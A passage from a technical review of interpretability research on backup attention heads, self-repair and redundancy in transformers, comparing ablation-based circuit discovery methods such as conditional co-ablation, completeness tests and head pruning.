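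The same work suggests that a linear law fits unusually well when the corrupted sentence only exchanges the names. If later components followed the law exactly, removing a head from a normal run would change the output as much as restoring it in a corrupted run. In GPT-2 small, the rank correlation between heads' effects under the two methods is 0.92 when the names are only exchanged, but 0.51 when the corrupted sentence uses unrelated names. Vaidvanathan and colleagues explain this by showing that interactions tend to be small when the two inputs are similar. A response that looks linear between sentences with exchanged names may therefore be much less linear when researchers delete a head or replace its output with something very different.

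### Neighbouring layers in ordinary runs

The cancellation that Patrawala and colleagues found between neighbouring layers is the best evidence that opposition can exist before any ablation, because it occurs in ordinary runs of five of the seven model families they tested. The average cosine similarity was about −0.2, far outside what chance would produce in vectors this large. When they compared a layer's output on one token with the next layer's output on a different token in Llama 3.1 8B, the average was −0.004 with a standard deviation of 0.033.

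Training produces this opposition. The open model OLMo 7B showed no consistent sign of it after 5% of training. It appeared in the middle layers by 21%, then grew stronger and spread to more layers.

The next layer's opposition grew when Patrawala and colleagues doubled the earlier layer's output, and weakened when they reduced it. This is evidence that the next layer responds to the earlier one, which negative similarity alone wouldn't show, since both could be responding to something earlier. Doubling the output is like setting $\lambda = 2$, whereas $\lambda$ never exceeded 1 in the experiments on true-or-false verdicts. A dormant backup wouldn't be expected to respond to a stronger signal, so this result favours a standing response. As on the other task, the response levels off when the change is large enough.

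Still, Patrawala and colleagues warn that the slight reinforcement they saw after removing a layer's output completely may come from a separate self-repair mechanism.

Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral are among the five families with this pattern, so the pattern may have contributed to the counterweights that Ahmad and colleagues found in those models. It probably doesn't fully explain them, because the cancellation mainly affects the next layer, while the strongest counterweight in Gemma is in layer 38 of 42, five layers after the later of the two core neurons.

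Researchers first documented backup heads in GPT-2, which doesn't show cancellation between whole neighbouring layers. Such cancellation therefore can't be necessary for backup behaviour. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that dropout in GPT-2 and Phi may explain why it is missing, but they haven't tested this.

GPT-2 does contain opposition, even though the pattern is missing. Head 10.7 is in the layer right after name movers 9.6 and 9.9 and opposes them strongly. An average over whole layers and ordinary text can easily miss a single head that acts on only a few directions. But because the pattern is missing, showing that GPT-2's backup heads were already opposing the name movers requires measurements of the heads themselves, not evidence from neighbouring layers.

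### Observations that would separate the two accounts

The simplest test is to change the earlier component slightly in the intact model. With own = 1 and $\gamma = -1$, a later component contributes 0.1 at $\lambda = 0.9$ and −0.1 at $\lambda = 1.1$. A dormant backup with a threshold contributes nothing at either value. This test also avoids the problem Gong and colleagues identified, because it measures how the candidate responds to another component, not just its own activity or importance.

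Small changes to the name movers' signal are better than large increases for telling whether a backup switches on or was already pushing the other way. Suppose a backup head supports "Mary" by attending to that name. Its attention can't fall below zero, so beyond some point a stronger signal from the name movers can't reduce its support. The response would then flatten out and look like a switch, even if it was linear around the intact model.

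For the backup heads in GPT-2 small, researchers could also scale the name movers' whole output gradually down to zero, instead of moving it towards the output for another name. This would also remove the part of the output that is the same whichever name they copy. If a backup's contribution rose steadily, that would support the view that it was already responding to the name movers. If it stayed flat and then rose, that would support a switch. Researchers would need to plot each backup separately and hold the normalization factor fixed so that rescaling doesn't itself bend the curve.

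Ahmad and colleagues say that a component would count against their account if it hardly responded to the core in the intact model but became active under ablation. They call this "genuine gating" and accept that nothing in their work rules it out. Heads 10.1 and 10.6 are obvious candidates, since both are on the original list of backups and neither responded clearly when the names were exchanged. Being on that list doesn't show that they become active under ablation, because Wang and colleagues didn't select heads by how much their contribution grew. If these two heads turn out to contribute much more once the name movers are deleted, the dormant account would be right about at least some backups, even though head 10.7 fits Ahmad and colleagues' account well.

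## Finding hidden components by ablating several together

Ablating a backup component alone in the intact model reveals little of what it can do, whether it switches on only after other components are ablated or was responding all along. Researchers have to ablate something else first. Wang and colleagues proposed a test for whether researchers have found everything that matters. If a circuit contains everything the model uses for a task, removing the same heads from the circuit and from the full model should affect both the same way.

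### The completeness test

Most researchers judge a circuit by its faithfulness, meaning how well it does the task by itself, but this can't reveal a missing backup. When Wang and colleagues mean-ablated every head outside their 26-head circuit, the logit difference fell by 0.46 from 3.56, so the circuit kept 87% of the model's performance. In the toy backup circuit, P alone gives a logit of 1, the same as P and B together, so leaving B out doesn't change the circuit's faithfulness.

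The completeness test catches this. Let $F(X)$ be the average logit difference when only the components in $X$ are active, $C$ the circuit and $M$ the full model. For every set $K$ of components in the circuit, the incompleteness score

$$|F(C\setminus K) - F(M\setminus K)|$$

should be small. If the proposed circuit contains only P, and $K$ is also P, then the circuit gives 0 while the model still gives 0.8, so the score is 0.8.

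A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million such sets, so Wang and colleagues had to sample them. Random sets and whole classes of heads, such as all the name movers, gave small scores. Wang and colleagues then built sets one head at a time, choosing each head to maximize the score, and reached 3.09. Removing some combinations of heads therefore affects the circuit and the model very differently. The sets built this way mostly mixed heads from several classes, and the researchers could not interpret them. Because this search targets the worst case, it doesn't show how common such failures are.

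In the same tests, a simpler circuit without the backups and negative heads fell short of the model by only 0.1, which makes it more faithful than the full circuit. But removing random sets and whole classes of heads was enough to show that it was incomplete, because the model did much better than the circuit after the same removals. A researcher who relied on faithfulness alone would have preferred the simpler circuit, which has no backups.

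### AND, OR and ADDER gates

Wang and colleagues illustrated completeness with a model that runs two identical circuits in parallel and needs only one of them, which is an OR gate. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, made gates the basis of a search method. They look at edges, the connections from one component to a later one, and classify them by how a receiving component combines its inputs. In their toy model, the receiver applies a simple function to the sum $x$ of two inputs, where $\text{ReLU}$ replaces negative numbers with zero:

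| Gate | Function | Both inputs | One input | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | $\text{ReLU}(x-1)$ | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| OR | $1-\text{ReLU}(1-x)$ | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| ADDER | $\text{ReLU}(x)$ | 2.5 | 1 or 1.5 | 0 |

As Heimersheim and Nanda noted, noising one input misses an OR gate and denoising one input misses an AND gate. Either method detects an ADDER gate. Chen and colleagues therefore search for a circuit with both methods. They classify an edge as AND if only noising finds it, as OR if only denoising finds it, and as ADDER if both do.

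Most automated searches use only noising, and their results on an OR gate depend on the algorithm. A greedy search tests edges one at a time and removes those that don't matter. It removes the first input it tests, which makes the second necessary, so it keeps the second. The search order therefore determines which input ends up in the circuit. A gradient method that scores each edge with all the others in place misses both inputs.

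Chen and colleagues tested the combined search on GPT-2 small with three tasks: the name task, completing the end year of a war, and choosing between words like "themselves" and "herself". They tested completeness by removing the whole circuit and measuring how much the output changed, which is easier than trying subsets. Removing a circuit found by the combined search did more damage than removing an equally large one found by noising alone. The results also depended less on the random seed. For circuits of 5,000 edges on the name task, two runs of the combined greedy search on average differed by 127 fewer edges than two runs with noising alone.

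The combined circuits were hardly more faithful than the ones from noising, and Chen and colleagues say their contribution is mainly theoretical for now. The classification also assumes the two searches are equally strict. If noising returns a larger circuit than denoising, some of the surplus ADDER edges will look like AND edges. Chen and colleagues handle this by giving both circuits the same number of edges.

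On the name task, the OR gates mostly joined heads that do the same thing, such as several S-inhibition heads feeding one backup name mover. Those heads are all active in the intact model, so this is overdetermination, the case Mueller considered hardest. The method is less suited to preemption, because noising and denoising both miss B in the toy backup circuit.

### Conditional co-ablation

Gong and colleagues designed their method for preemption. The researcher supplies a set of components $S$, such as the three name movers, and the method ranks all other components by how much their ablation effects grow when $S$ is also ablated.

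Let $z_0$ be the logits of the intact model and $z_A$ the logits after ablating a set $A$. A candidate $u$ has one effect in the intact model and another after the removal of $S$:

$$\delta_u = z_0 - z_{\{u\}}, \qquad \delta_{u|S} = z_S - z_{S\cup\{u\}}$$

Each of these is a list of changes, one per token in the vocabulary. To turn a list $v$ into a single size, Gong and colleagues take its variance, weighting each token by its probability $p_i$ in the intact model, and average over prompts:

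$$\mathcal{E}(v) = \sum_i p_i\,(v_i-\bar v)^2, \qquad \bar v = \sum_i p_i v_i$$

This ignores any change that shifts all logits equally and gives most weight to tokens the model considers likely. The method never needs to know which answer is correct. The score is the growth in size:

$$\text{comp}_u(S) = \mathcal{E}(\delta_{u|S}) - \mathcal{E}(\delta_u)$$

In the toy circuits, if we follow only one logit and measure the size of an effect by its square, B scores $0.8^2 - 0 = 0.64$, because ablating it has no effect while P is intact but lowers the logit by 0.8 once P is ablated. N scores $0 - 0.7^2 = -0.49$, because it has nothing left to cancel once P is ablated. The score therefore separates backup from erasure, whereas the interaction between the two components is about equally large in both circuits.

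For the linear rule from the toy circuits, where a component can supply $b$ and opposes P with strength $e$, the score is

$$b^2-(b-e)^2 = e(2b-e)$$

The score is positive only if $b$ is more than half of $e$. A component with $b = 0.3$ and $e = 0.7$ could supply 0.3 of the answer but scores −0.07, so the method would rank this partial backup below components that do nothing.

### Why the intact model can hide a backup

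Gong and colleagues prove that scores based on each component's behaviour in the intact model can fail completely. Their proof constructs a model in which the contribution to the logit is

$$q + (1-q)\,a_b$$

Here $q$ is 1 while $S$ is present and 0 after it is removed, and $a_b$ is the activation of a backup $b$. The model also has an irrelevant component $n$, whose activation does not appear in the formula. The activations of $b$ and $n$ are both 1 in the intact model.

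With $q = 1$, the contribution is 1 whatever $a_b$ is. The backup and the irrelevant component then have the same activation, and both have zero derivative and zero ablation effect, so any score computed from those three quantities must be the same for both. With $q = 0$, the contribution is $a_b$. Ablating $b$ now lowers the contribution by 1, while ablating $n$ still has no effect.

The proof is correct, but it shows only that such a model can exist, not that real backups are like this. It also covers only scores based on each candidate alone, which excludes any score that relates a candidate to the name movers, even if that score uses only the intact model.

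### The interaction expansion

A second result explains what the conditional effect contains. The interaction $I$ of a set of components is the part of their joint effect that smaller subsets don't account for. For two components,

$$I_{\{P,B\}} = \delta_{\{P,B\}} - \delta_P - \delta_B$$

In the backup circuit, the interaction is $1 - 0.2 - 0 = 0.8$. B's effect after P is removed equals its effect in the intact model plus the interaction, $0 + 0.8 = 0.8$.

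If $S$ consists of two components, the expansion has four terms:

$$\delta_{u|S} = \delta_u + I_{\{u,1\}} + I_{\{u,2\}} + I_{\{u,1,2\}}$$

Suppose the logit stays at 1 as long as at least one of P1, P2 and B is present. Removing any one or two of them changes nothing, so the first three terms are zero for B, and the last is 1. Ablating components in pairs would therefore never reveal B. Conditional co-ablation finds it because it removes P1 and P2 together before testing B. In general, it measures the sum of all the terms without computing each one.

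On the name task, the higher-order terms matter little. A version of the score that uses only pairs finds the backups almost as well, though it needs 567 runs over the prompts instead of 283.

### Recovering the eight backups

Gong and colleagues ranked the 141 heads in GPT-2 small that are not name movers and checked where the eight documented backup heads placed. They report ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backup head ranks above a randomly chosen non-backup head. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means every backup ranks above every other head.

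| Ranking | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|
| Ablating each head in the intact model | 0.603 |
| GradDrop in the intact model | 0.665 |
| Ablation effect after removing the name movers | 0.758 |
| Conditional co-ablation, pairs only | 0.927 |
| Conditional co-ablation | 0.941 |

Four of the eight backups ranked in the top eight, and about six in the top twenty. Comparison with the third row shows that removing the name movers isn't enough by itself. Many heads are important both before and after the removal, and only the subtraction takes them out of the ranking.

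The gap between 0.941 and 0.665 makes the intact model seem less informative than it is. Gong and colleagues also ranked heads, with nothing ablated, by how closely the size of their output tracks that of the name movers from prompt to prompt, and got 0.93. Ranking heads by how much they attend to the correct name gave 0.96. The attention ranking requires knowing in advance what a name mover does, so it wouldn't help on an unfamiliar task, but the output-size ranking needs only the set $S$, which conditional co-ablation needs too.

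As a control, Gong and colleagues tested whether removing any three heads would expose the same backups. From 5,000 random sets of three, they selected the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, damage to the task and overall change to the output. With these as $S$, the ROC-AUC averaged 0.40, worse than guessing. So the response depends on which heads are removed, not just on the size of the disturbance. Freezing normalization raised the score to 0.983, which rules out rescaling as the source of the result.

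### Freezing and completing the circuit

Gong and colleagues tested whether the top-ranked heads compensate for the name movers by ablating the name movers while freezing the top eight heads at their outputs from the intact model. Freezing these heads lowered the logit difference by a further 0.90, compared with 0.57 for the documented backups and 0.27 for random heads.

This is good evidence that the heads respond, but not that they are backups. Under the linear rule, freezing a component causes a drop of $e$, the strength of its response, whether or not it can supply any of the answer. None of the top eight heads by GradDrop was a documented backup, yet freezing them caused a drop of 1.36.

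Gong and colleagues then added their top eight heads to a circuit without backups. Their version of the incompleteness score compares how much the circuit and the full model lose when the name movers are removed from both. The score fell from 0.47 to 0.24, whereas adding random heads gave 0.50. These figures cover a single choice of $K$, so they aren't comparable with the worst case of 3.09. The documented circuit, including its backups, scored 0.30. Choosing heads only by their effect after the removal gave the best score, 0.18, although only one of those heads was a documented backup. The gap can therefore shrink even when few of the added heads are documented backups.

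In the opposite test, Gong and colleagues removed the name movers together with eight selected heads and compared the result with removing the documented backups. The logit differences were 0.99 apart on average when conditional co-ablation selected the eight heads, and 1.24 apart when the heads were random. They describe this as a close match, which seems to overstate the agreement.

The only documented backups are in GPT-2 small, so the tests on eight other models used induction heads. In each model, Gong and colleagues ablated the four strongest induction heads and then ten more heads, and measured how well the model still continued a repeated sequence. Heads chosen by conditional co-ablation did more damage than random ones in all eight models, 6.7 times as much on average. But GradDrop, which uses only the intact model, did about as well, with an average of 6.9 times. One possible reason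 is that the additional induction heads already contribute in the intact model, so little of their effect is hidden until other heads are ablated.

### Which backups respond

Gong and colleagues also ran a version of the test that would help decide whether backups switch on. They scaled the name movers' whole output down to zero in four steps. The damage from ablating a backup, averaged over all eight, rose from 0.047 to 0.062, 0.076, 0.090 and 0.104. The increases are nearly equal, which favours a response that is always present over one that switches on, even though the paper calls the backups dormant. The average could still hide a switch in one of the heads.

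Vaidyanathan and colleagues, in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, measured several backups separately, before and after ablating the name movers:

| Head | Effect on the logit difference before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 11.2 | −0.36 | 0.24 |
| 10.2 | 0.05 | 0.31 |
| 10.6 | not given | 0.10 higher |
| 11.9 | not given | 0.07 higher |
| 9.0, 10.1, 10.10 | not given | changed by at most 0.02 |

Three of the four heads that most resemble spare name movers barely respond. One of them, 9.0, could not have responded, because it can't read the output of any name mover. Heads 11.2 and 10.2, which respond most here, also had the steepest slopes of any backups when Ahmad and colleagues swapped the two names.

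This result counts against head 10.1 as a candidate for a true switch, but head 10.6 remains one. Head 10.6 showed no clear response when the names were exchanged, but Gong and colleagues found that its direct contribution rose from 0.07 to 0.21 when they deleted the name movers. This fits the idea that some backups respond to a part of the name movers' output that doesn't depend on which name they copy.

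### Why one drop is 5% and the other 11%

In the original experiment, ablating the name movers lowered the logit difference from 3.56 by about 0.18, or about 5%. In the work of Gong and colleagues, it lowered the logit difference from 2.57 by 0.28, or 11%. The percentages differ partly because the intact values differ, since a loss of 0.28 would have been only 8% of 3.56.

The intact values differ because the prompts differ. Wang and colleagues used 15 templates and varied the order of the names, while Gong and colleagues used one template that always puts the correct name first. The type of ablation also differs, since Wang and colleagues used mean ablation and Gong and colleagues used zero ablation. Nobody has varied these choices one at a time, but the type of ablation is probably not the main cause, since Erramilli used mean ablation and found a loss of 0.30.

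Either figure is tiny compared with the name movers' direct contribution, which Gong and colleagues put at 2.52. The backups alone don't explain the gap. Ablating them lowers the model's preference for the correct name by 0.30, and ablating them together with the name movers lowers it by 1.30, which still leaves about half of the original preference. When the name movers are ablated, the backups' direct contributions rise by 1.11 in total, and those of the remaining 133 heads rise by 1.17, from −0.77 to 0.39. Some of the 1.17 rise must come from the negative heads having less to suppress.

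### Interactions between a circuit and everything else

Interactions also connect a whole circuit to the rest of the model. Vaidyanathan and colleagues show that the effect of ablating a set of components is the sum of their separate effects plus an interaction for every combination of two or more of them. They then treated the 26 heads of the name circuit as one part and the other 118 heads as another, replacing each head's output with its output on a sentence with unrelated names. Over 1,000 pairs of sentences, the average results were:

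| Ablated | Loss in logit difference |
|---|---|
| The circuit | 4.75 |
| All heads outside the circuit | 1.44 |
| All 144 heads | 3.68 |

Ablating every head does less damage than ablating the circuit alone. The heads outside the circuit help by 1.44 while the circuit is present, but push towards the wrong name by 1.08 once it is ablated. The interaction is the difference between these two effects, −2.52. So ablation can also exaggerate what a circuit does, because about 1.08 of the 4.75 lost by ablating the circuit comes from the remaining heads.

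Combining noising and denoising helps here for a different reason than with logic gates. Denoising ranks the four backups that resemble name movers between 4th and 12th of all heads, while noising ranks them between 15th and 128th. But denoising misses most of the heads that detect the repeated name, because those heads are useful only if the later heads they feed also work. Noising ranks all nine duplicate-token, induction and previous-token heads in its top 26, while denoising ranks only one of them that high.

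The two rankings also disagree in models other than GPT-2 small. Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared them in larger GPT-2 models and in Pythia, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1. On the name task with unrelated names, the rank correlation fell as low as 0.15, in GPT-2 medium. By contrast, there were no interactions in 99 of 129 small transformers that researchers had compiled from simple programs to serve as benchmarks with known circuits. A search method could therefore do well on those benchmarks without being tested on backup components.

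### Learning which sets to ablate

Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, try to account for interactions without a starting set. They ablate many random sets of components and, in some runs, also hold some later components at their intact outputs. They call the held components witnesses, a term from Halpern and Pearl's theory of causation. In the toy backup circuit, P scores 0.2 if B is free to respond and 1 if B is a witness or is ablated along with P. Averaging over many such runs gives P a score between 0.2 and 1, even if the researcher doesn't know that B is the backup.

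In GPT-2 small, the backup group scores 0.74 under ordinary ablation and the name movers only 0.14. With witnesses, the backups score 0.60 and the name movers 1.16. The second ordering is the right one for the intact model, where most of the contribution comes from the name movers.

Sampling enough sets for every head would take too long in a large model, so Vaidyanathan and colleagues built a learner that finds the sets worth testing:

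1. It gives every head an adjustable weight and draws sets of heads at random, favouring those with higher weights.
2. It ablates each set and measures the damage.
3. It adjusts the weights to favour sets that do more damage.
4. It repeats this with smaller and smaller sets. In Llama-3.1-8B, these shrink from 142 heads to 7.

They tested it on GPT-2 small, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.1-8B, using five tasks, including the name task, two-digit addition and tracking which object is in which box. The scores below are averages over circuits of different sizes, with more weight on small ones. "Specific damage" is the damage to the task minus the average damage to the other tasks.

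| Method | Damage when removed | Faithfulness | Specific damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learner, one setting per model | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| Ablating each head alone | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| Best gradient method in each column | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.45 |

The learner barely beats ordinary single-head ablation. Its averages rise to 0.67, 0.61 and 0.54 with settings tuned for each task and measure, but Vaidyanathan and colleagues chose these settings using those same scores, so some of the gain may be luck. Starting with large sets improved the results in all three models. Holding all the available witnesses fixed made every score worse in GPT-2 small and Llama, and in Qwen3 it improved only specific damage. The correction that puts the name movers back above their backups therefore doesn't generally lead to better circuits.

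### Is single ablation good enough for discovery?

That near tie supports a defence of ordinary circuit discovery. Component effects are heavy-tailed, meaning that a few components matter a lot and most hardly matter. A search only has to separate these two groups, and partial repair rarely moves a component from one to the other. If ablating an important head has an effect of 2.0 and ablating a typical head has an effect of 0.01, repairing 70% of the loss still leaves the important head with a measured effect of 0.6, sixty times the typical effect.

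Head 9.9 in GPT-2 small is a good test case because it ranks first of 144 heads under denoising but only twelfth under noising. The noising rank is high enough to include it in a circuit of 26 heads, but not in one of ten.

This is a reasonable defence if the goal is to find the components that contribute most in the intact model. It depends on repair being partial, which isn't guaranteed. In the three smaller Pythia models that Gupta and colleagues tested on the name task, the remaining components more than compensated for the ablated group. The defence also doesn't extend to backups. Head 10.2 has an ablation score of 0.05 because it contributes very little in the intact model, not because something repaired its loss, so a better threshold would not help. Predicting what the model will do after losing the name movers requires knowing about 10.2, which single ablations won't reveal.

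### What joint ablation costs

GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of heads and 487,344 sets of three, and trying every set of eleven to find the eleven name movers and backups would be impossible. Fixing the first set makes the search manageable because the number of runs then grows only in proportion to the number of candidates. Conditional co-ablation takes about six seconds on GPT-2 small and six minutes on Llama-3.1-8B, using 48 prompts. The learner in *Slaying the Hydra* took 14–16 minutes on the slowest task in Llama, compared with 97 minutes for ablating every head separately, but it was slower than separate ablation in the two smaller models.

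A researcher has to supply the first set before it can be fixed. Gong and colleagues found that a single name mover was enough to recover the backups (ROC-AUC 0.94), so the set can be incomplete, but it shouldn't include unrelated heads. Adding one unrelated head to the three name movers lowered the ROC-AUC to 0.92, and adding four lowered it to 0.74. On a task nobody has studied, a researcher would have to find the first set with single ablations or gradients, which can miss components. If two components do the same work at once, neither may stand out enough to be a starting point.

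Larger ablations also take the model further from its normal operation, so a large effect may only reflect general damage to the model. Gong and colleagues check for this by measuring how much the same ablation changes predictions on unrelated text. Removing the name movers and the eight heads that GradDrop ranked highest changed those predictions more than three times as much as removing the name movers and the heads chosen by conditional co-ablation. Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues instead measure how much removing heads chosen for one task harms the other tasks. On four of the five tasks in Qwen3-1.7B, removing the heads chosen by one gradient method harmed the intended task about as much as removing those chosen by the best methods. For three tasks, however, it harmed the other tasks more than the intended one.

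## How redundant trained networks are, and why

People often call a component redundant when a model still works after losing it, but the word covers three different properties. A component is removable if the model does about as well without it. Two components are substitutes if one can perform the other's function. A behaviour has alternative circuits if several different subsets of the model explain it equally well.

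A component can be removable without having a substitute if it does nothing on the task. A network can also contain several acceptable circuits without any component substituting for another. Suppose ten components each add 0.1 to a logit, none of them responds to the others, and a researcher accepts any circuit that keeps at least 90% of the total. Any nine of the ten components then form an acceptable circuit, which gives ten different nine-component circuits even though no component compensates for the loss of another.

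### Pruning in 2019

Much of the early evidence for redundancy came from pruning, which permanently removes parts of a trained network, usually to make it smaller or faster. In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) zeroed attention heads in BERT and in a translation model. They removed, one at a time, the 96 heads in the translation model's encoder, which processes the source sentence. Only 8 removals changed translation quality significantly, and 4 of those improved it. Most layers also did about as well with only their best head as with all sixteen, provided the other layers stayed intact.

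Removing heads from all layers together was much more damaging. Michel and colleagues could prune about 20% of the heads in the translation model and 40% of those in BERT before performance dropped noticeably, and pruning more made it drop sharply.

Removing the encoder's heads one at a time gave a misleading picture of their combined importance. The intact model scores 36.05 on BLEU, a measure of how closely a translation matches human ones. The effects of removing each of the 96 heads alone add up to a gain of about 2.5 points, so if the effects were additive, removing all of these heads would improve the translations. Instead, pruning 80% of them together lowered the score to around 30. Most of the individual effects are too small to distinguish from noise, but noise probably can't explain such a large gap between the additive prediction and the result.

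A small drop in performance after removing a head therefore doesn't show that the head was inactive. The name mover heads in GPT-2 small write most of the answer, yet ablating all three reduces the logit difference by only 5–11%. Rushing and Nanda suggest that self-repair may also explain why removing single heads had so little effect in Michel and colleagues' 2019 experiments. But other heads might have been performing the same function all along, or the models might tolerate small losses until they add up. The 2019 experiments measured only final performance, which can't distinguish these explanations.

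Some heads probably do no useful work, though. *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026) analyses a simplified model of attention with $H$ heads and a task that depends on $F$ hidden features. About $H - F$ of the heads could be removed without a significant loss, leaving roughly one head per feature. With ordinary softmax, the surplus heads still attended to irrelevant tokens, because attention weights must sum to one.

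Pruning looks even more successful when the model can adapt to it. Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, put an adjustable gate on each encoder head of a trained English–Russian translation model, then continued training the encoder with a penalty on open gates. They removed 38 of its 48 heads, and its BLEU score fell by only 0.15 points. But as heads were removed, some of the remaining ones took on new functions. For example, heads that had attended to neighbouring words began to track grammatical relations as well. Ten heads are therefore enough after further training, but the other 38 may still have been useful in the original model.

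Voita and colleagues also pruned heads throughout the model and compared the pruned models with models that had the same number of heads from the start. The full 144-head model scored 29.6.

| Heads | BLEU, pruned from the full model | BLEU, trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|
| 75 | 29.62 | 29.47 |
| 58 | 29.36 | 28.95 |
| 36 | 29.06 | 28.56 |
| 26 | 28.90 | 28.41 |

The pruned models did better at every size. Some of that advantage may come from their additional training, but extra heads also seem to help a model learn, even if the finished model doesn't need them. A network could therefore end up with surplus heads for reasons unrelated to surviving damage.

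### Models trained to be sparse

Later work suggests that the connections within attention are similarly redundant. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, fine-tuned GPT-2 and OLMo-7B with a gate on every attention connection between two tokens. The training closed as many gates as it could while keeping the loss near its original value. GPT-2 kept 0.22% of its connections, and its loss rose from 3.48 to about 3.50. OLMo kept 0.44%, and its loss rose from 2.25 to about 2.29.

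Draye and colleagues take this as a sign that much of the computation in attention is redundant. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, also suggests that many attention patterns may be redundant noise. But these models, like the pruned translation models, had a chance to adapt. Draye and colleagues note that forcing a trained model to keep only its strongest connections, without retraining, breaks its performance. So the original model was using at least some of the connections that it could learn to do without.

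Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained models from scratch on Python code with most weights fixed at zero. In the sparsest, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. On simple tasks such as closing a string with the right quotation mark, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than in ordinary models with the same loss. When they ablated a circuit and left the rest of the model intact, performance on the task collapsed, so nothing outside the circuit could take over. But ablating the whole name circuit in GPT-2 small, backups included, is also very damaging, so this result doesn't show that sparsity eliminates backups.

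Some duplication survived even in these models. In a circuit that tracks how deeply a Python list is nested, attention layer 2 writes the depth to one channel of the residual stream, and layer 3 writes nearly the same thing to the same channel. One head in layer 3 repeats the calculation, and another copies layer 2's result. Zeroing layer 3's contribution to the channel raised the loss by 0.004 nats per token, but replacing it with a linear function of layer 2's contribution raised the loss by only 0.0007. Layer 3 adds almost no information of its own, but the model still depends on the size of what it writes. Removing a component can therefore raise the loss even when it duplicates another's work.

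### Different circuits with the same function

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested whether circuits that look different also work differently. In their main task, the model has to continue a repeated sequence, so after "A B C D … A B C" it should predict "D". They drew the tokens from four frequency bands, from rare to common, plus a control set. For each band and the control set, they ran an automated circuit search three times in each of five Pythia models.

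The 75 resulting circuits differed between bands, and those for rare tokens were larger. But connections found for only one band generally helped on the others too. In every model except the smallest, the connections shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Repeated searches on the same band also produced different circuits.

Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to the problem greedy searches have with OR gates. When two routes can do the same job, a small difference in the input can determine which one the search discards. To check that their tests could detect real differences, they trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue. In those models, the circuits did differ in function as well as structure.

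The way researchers evaluate a circuit can hide these differences. Many studies keep every outgoing connection of a selected component, not just those the search selected. Restoring the discarded connections raised the apparent accuracy of some circuits by as much as 85 percentage points.

These results are good evidence that different circuits don't necessarily implement different mechanisms. They are weaker evidence that the models have several independent ways to do the task, because the circuits share a core that accounts for nearly all of the performance. The connections that vary could each contribute only a little, like the ten components that each add 0.1. A better test would be to remove the core and see whether the model can still continue the sequence using the other connections.

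### Dropout and natural dropout

A language model never loses an attention layer in normal use, so, as McGrath and colleagues point out, the ability to replace one looks like a waste of parameters. This puzzle about why models compensate for ablation applies only to real substitutes, which can supply part of the answer themselves (the quantity $b$ in the linear rule), and not to erasure.

Wang and colleagues guessed in 2022 that dropout causes compensation, since a network that randomly loses parts during training does better with more than one way to reach an answer. McGrath and colleagues wrote that their model, which was trained without dropout, disproved this. Their model does show that compensation doesn't require dropout, but dropout could still make it stronger. Comparing their model with GPT-2 can't settle whether it does, since the two also differ in size, training data and design.

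A cleaner test would be to train otherwise identical models at several dropout rates and use joint ablation to estimate $b$ in each. If dropout creates backups, $b$ should rise with the dropout rate. Measuring only $R$ could mislead, because dropout may also change how much components oppose one another, as Patrawala and colleagues suspect.

McGrath and colleagues offered a replacement explanation, a conjecture they call "natural dropout". Gradient descent might occasionally break a component during training, and a network that could cope with this would have an advantage. This could leave backups behind, for example, if training responds to a break by strengthening other components that can do the same job, and these keep the ability after the broken component recovers.

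Removable heads appear during training. Michel and colleagues pruned a small translation model after each pass through its training data. After each of the first two passes, performance fell in proportion to the share of heads they removed. From the tenth pass on, they could remove up to 40% of the heads and keep 85–90% of the original score. This is consistent with natural dropout, but also with a simpler process in which the important work gradually concentrates in fewer heads.

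Researchers could test the conjecture by saving a model at short intervals during training and looking for components whose contribution suddenly collapses. If natural dropout creates backups, such collapses should occur, and the components whose contributions collapsed most often should have the strongest backups in the finished model.

### Iterative inference

Rushing and Nanda favour a different explanation, the iterative inference hypothesis. On this view, many layers each improve a running guess about the next token, rather than preparing inputs for one elaborate calculation. Several heads in different layers may be able to do the same job, such as copying a name. An early component writes a signal that a name is needed, and the first capable head copies the name in response and probably also writes a signal that the job is done. If we ablate that head, the job remains undone, so a later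 head does it.

Part of Rushing and Nanda's evidence is the experiment in which backup heads began to copy names when given the residual stream from before the name movers. They also found what they call self-repressing heads. When they added the output of head 21.1 in GPT-2 medium to the residual stream that the head reads and reran the model, the head's direct effect shrank, and it shrank more as they added more of the output. They suggest that such heads may write a signal that their task no longer needs doing.

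Other mechanisms could also produce this result. A negative head would have a smaller direct effect after receiving its own output, because that output would leave it less to suppress. Adding a large vector also changes the normalization, which shrinks everything else the head reads. Normalization can't explain every case, since some heads had a larger direct effect after receiving their own output. Adding an unrelated vector of the same size would still be a useful control.

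Transformers that make predictions from tabular data can also recover from changes to their layers. *Is One Layer Enough?* (2026) tested the effects of skipping, repeating or swapping layers in these models. In some cases, performance dropped right after the altered layer and recovered in the following ones, as we'd expect if each layer improves the model's guess. But one model, TabPFN 2.5, typically didn't recover from changes to its early layers, so those layers may do work that later ones can't repeat.

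Rushing and Nanda also list evidence against the hypothesis. Induction heads and previous-token heads did not seem to show self-repair, and the S-inhibition heads belong to a circuit whose steps must happen in order. Rushing and Nanda suggest that some jobs are too basic or too demanding to spread over many layers. But the apparent lack of repair is weak evidence, because direct effects can't reveal repair for such heads and joint ablations have found signs of compensation among induction heads.

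In GPT-2 small, the backup heads most like name movers don't take over most strongly when the name movers are ablated. Heads 10.1 and 10.10 barely respond, and 9.0 can't respond at all. This suggests that the backups aren't simply later heads that do the same job.

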